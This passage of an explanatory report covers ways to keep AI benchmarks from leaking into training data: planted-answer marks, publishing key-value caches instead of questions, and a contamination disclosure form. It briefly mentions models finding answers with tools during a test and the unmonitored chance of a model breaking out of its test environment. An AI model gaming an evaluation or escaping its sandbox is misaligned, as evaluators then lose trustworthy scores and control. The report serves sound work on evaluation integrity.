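The builder's own random choices determine this rate, so the calculation avoids Zhang, Das and colleagues' objection to membership tests. The method also works with closed models because it needs only ordinary access to them.

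Cheng and colleagues tested the marking method on five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They trained each model on the marked benchmark for one pass. With eight phrases, four of the models matched all eight targets and the fifth matched seven. Before this training, no model had matched more than one.

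Builders can also use the method for open-ended questions if they replace the answer options with something else easy to check. The researchers used ten categories based on how a response begins, such as by thanking the user for the question. Detection was less consistent on open-ended questions. With six phrases, Llama 2 matched only four targets, which still gives a false-positive rate of 0.127%.

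The test is more likely to miss a contaminated model than to flag a clean one. All five models were small and had just been trained on the benchmark. In pre-training, a single copy would be mixed in with trillions of other tokens, and most of the training would come after it. The researchers also tested the models without step-by-step reasoning. A model that first works out the right answer may not give the planted answer, even if it was trained on it.

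A developer who wants to cheat can also look for the repeated phrases and delete the marked questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such defences are possible, but argue that needing them at least makes cheating harder. If somebody copies an ordinary question onto a forum, the copy also won't include the marks.

Planted answers also make a benchmark harder for honest users to score. Part of the published answer key is wrong, so anyone who scores a model has to leave out the marked questions. If the builder publishes a list of them, developers can use it to remove those questions from training data. If the builder keeps the list secret, other people can't calculate correct scores. The method doesn't work for existing benchmarks, because the builder has to add the marks before release.

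### Publishing a benchmark that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't train on. Most current language models are Transformers, which process a prompt in layers. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and stores them in a cache. To begin its answer without the text, the model needs only this cache and one more list of numbers, which represents the last token just before the final layer.

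Training on next-token prediction, by contrast, requires the text itself. The builder would therefore publish the cache, the extra list and the plain-text reference answer for each question, but not the question itself.

Each model has its own internal representation, so a cache made for one doesn't work with another. The researchers suggest that builders prepare caches for one widely used "anchor" model, and that evaluators translate them for other models using mathematical mappings. They cite experiments that joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. But theirs is a position paper, and it reports no experiment in which a model was tested on a complete benchmark in this form.

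The most serious objection is that people may be able to recover the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues report that attackers have reconstructed text from such caches, although this is much harder with the attention mechanisms in many newer models. They suggest adding noise or disguising the numbers. A simpler attack may be to instruct a model to repeat the question, since a cache that lets it answer the question may also let it follow that instruction. Keeping the anchor model's parameters secret would make this harder, but then a trusted organisation would have to prepare the caches for everyone else.

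The format also may not prevent all training, because a developer could load the cache for a question and adjust the model until it produces the published answer.

As with a private test set, readers can't check the questions for mistakes. The researchers propose publishing some sample questions and checking whether the anchor model gives similar results with the cache and with the text. Similar results would show that the conversion worked, but not that the original questions were sound.

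The proposal works only for Transformers, and it works poorly for conversations or tasks in which the model's actions change what happens next. It also requires large files. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes, although the researchers think compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes with that compression.

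Only the developer could run the test on a closed model, because the model's interface accepts text rather than caches. Outsiders would therefore have to trust the developer's score.

### Recording what is unknown

Models with tools can also find answers during a test, for example on the web, and no step taken before or during training prevents this.

Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend attaching a disclosure form to every published score. It has four fields:

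- **Strata:** the scores for different groups of items, such as common and rare diseases.
- **Elicitation budget:** the software used to run the model, the number of attempts, and the computation allowed.
- **Contamination controls:** a separate entry for each of five types of contamination.
- **Regeneration:** whether others can produce fresh items with a published procedure.

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who enters "unknown" should say whether nobody outside the developer could know, whether nobody checked, or whether the information is confidential. Here are all five entries in the researchers' sample record for the clinical-genomics benchmark:

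| Type | How the answer reaches the model | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item was in the training data | Controlled |
| Derivative | The source material was in the training data | Not controlled |
| Temporal | The training data revealed the outcome the item asks about | Unknown, because developers report their own cutoffs |
| Distributional | The training data contained many items of the same pattern | Not controlled |
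| Acquired | The model found the answer during the test | Controlled |

The last entry is too confident. The evaluators had switched off network access and read the transcripts, but nobody had monitored whether the model broke out of its test environment. Under the form's rules, the entry should be "unknown", and the software that checks completed forms flags it.

Angulo and colleagues audited current disclosures by having two outside coders examine 41 documents, 38 of which met the inclusion criteria. None of the 38 addressed all five types of contamination. Only 5% fully reported how direct contamination was handled, and 13% gave a complete elicitation budget.

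These percentages are rough. The coders independently agreed on 45% to 83% of the documents, depending on the field, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. The coders also looked at only the first capability score in each document's main text, so some documents may have disclosed more about other scores.

The form also relies on evaluators to report honestly. It makes a missing answer easy to see, but it can't expose a false one.
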